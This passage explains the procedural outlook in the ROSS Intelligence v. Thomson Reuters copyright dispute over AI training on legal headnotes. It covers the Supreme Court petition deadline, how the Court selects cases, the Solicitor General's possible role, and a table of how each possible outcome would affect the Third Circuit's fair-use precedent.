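Faisal reports that ROSS still intends to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, and that Thomson Reuters has not commented publicly on the denial. ROSS has until March 2, 2027, 90 days after the denial, to file its petition, and a justice can extend the deadline by up to 60 days. If the Court agreed to hear the case that spring, it would probably hear argument in the term that begins in October 2027 and rule by the summer of 2028.

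The appeals court normally returns a case to the trial court seven days after it denies rehearing. ROSS can ask for a delay while it petitions the Supreme Court, and it has a strong practical reason to ask. Bibas paused the case in 2025 partly out of concern that a trial would use up ROSS's remaining money.

Four of the nine justices must vote to hear a case. They receive several thousand petitions a year and hear about 60 cases, often choosing questions on which appeals courts disagree. Appeals courts do not yet disagree about AI training. The justices may prefer to wait for a case about generative AI, such as an appeal from Stein's eventual ruling, or for a final judgment in ROSS's own case. The importance of the question favours ROSS, as does its decision not to contest the copying on appeal, which makes the legal issues fairly easy to isolate.

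The Justice Department could have more influence at this stage than it did before the panel, because the Supreme Court sometimes asks the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, whether to take a case. The department has already told one court that AI training is fair use. But it could maintain that position and still advise the justices to wait for a case about a language model.

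The possible outcomes would affect the precedent in different ways:

| What happens | Effect on the Third Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|
| The Supreme Court declines the case | The ruling still binds courts in the Third Circuit, but the refusal adds nothing to its authority |
| The Court affirms on fair use | The Court's own reasoning binds every court in the country |
| The Court reverses on fair use | The panel's fair-use ruling loses its force, and developers everywhere can rely on the Court's reasons |
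| The Court finds the headnotes unprotected | ROSS defeats the claims over those headnotes, and the Court may say nothing about AI training |
| The Court tells the Third Circuit to reconsider | The panel's decision loses its force until the Third Circuit rules again |
| The companies settle before the Court acts | The ruling normally stays in force |

If the justices declined the case, the Third Circuit's ruling would stand for now, but ROSS could ask again after the trial in Delaware, because the Supreme Court can review questions that an appeals court decided earlier in the same lawsuit. Faisal's statement that the ruling would then be final is therefore true only for the time being. ROSS closed in 2021, however, and might not be able to afford to continue that long.

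Some of ROSS's allies may not want the Supreme Court to take this case. The panel's ruling isn't binding in California or New York, but if the justices affirmed it in broad terms, developers sued there would be bound by a precedent based on facts unlike their own. A company such as OpenAI might prefer that the Court first consider AI training in a case about a general-purpose model.
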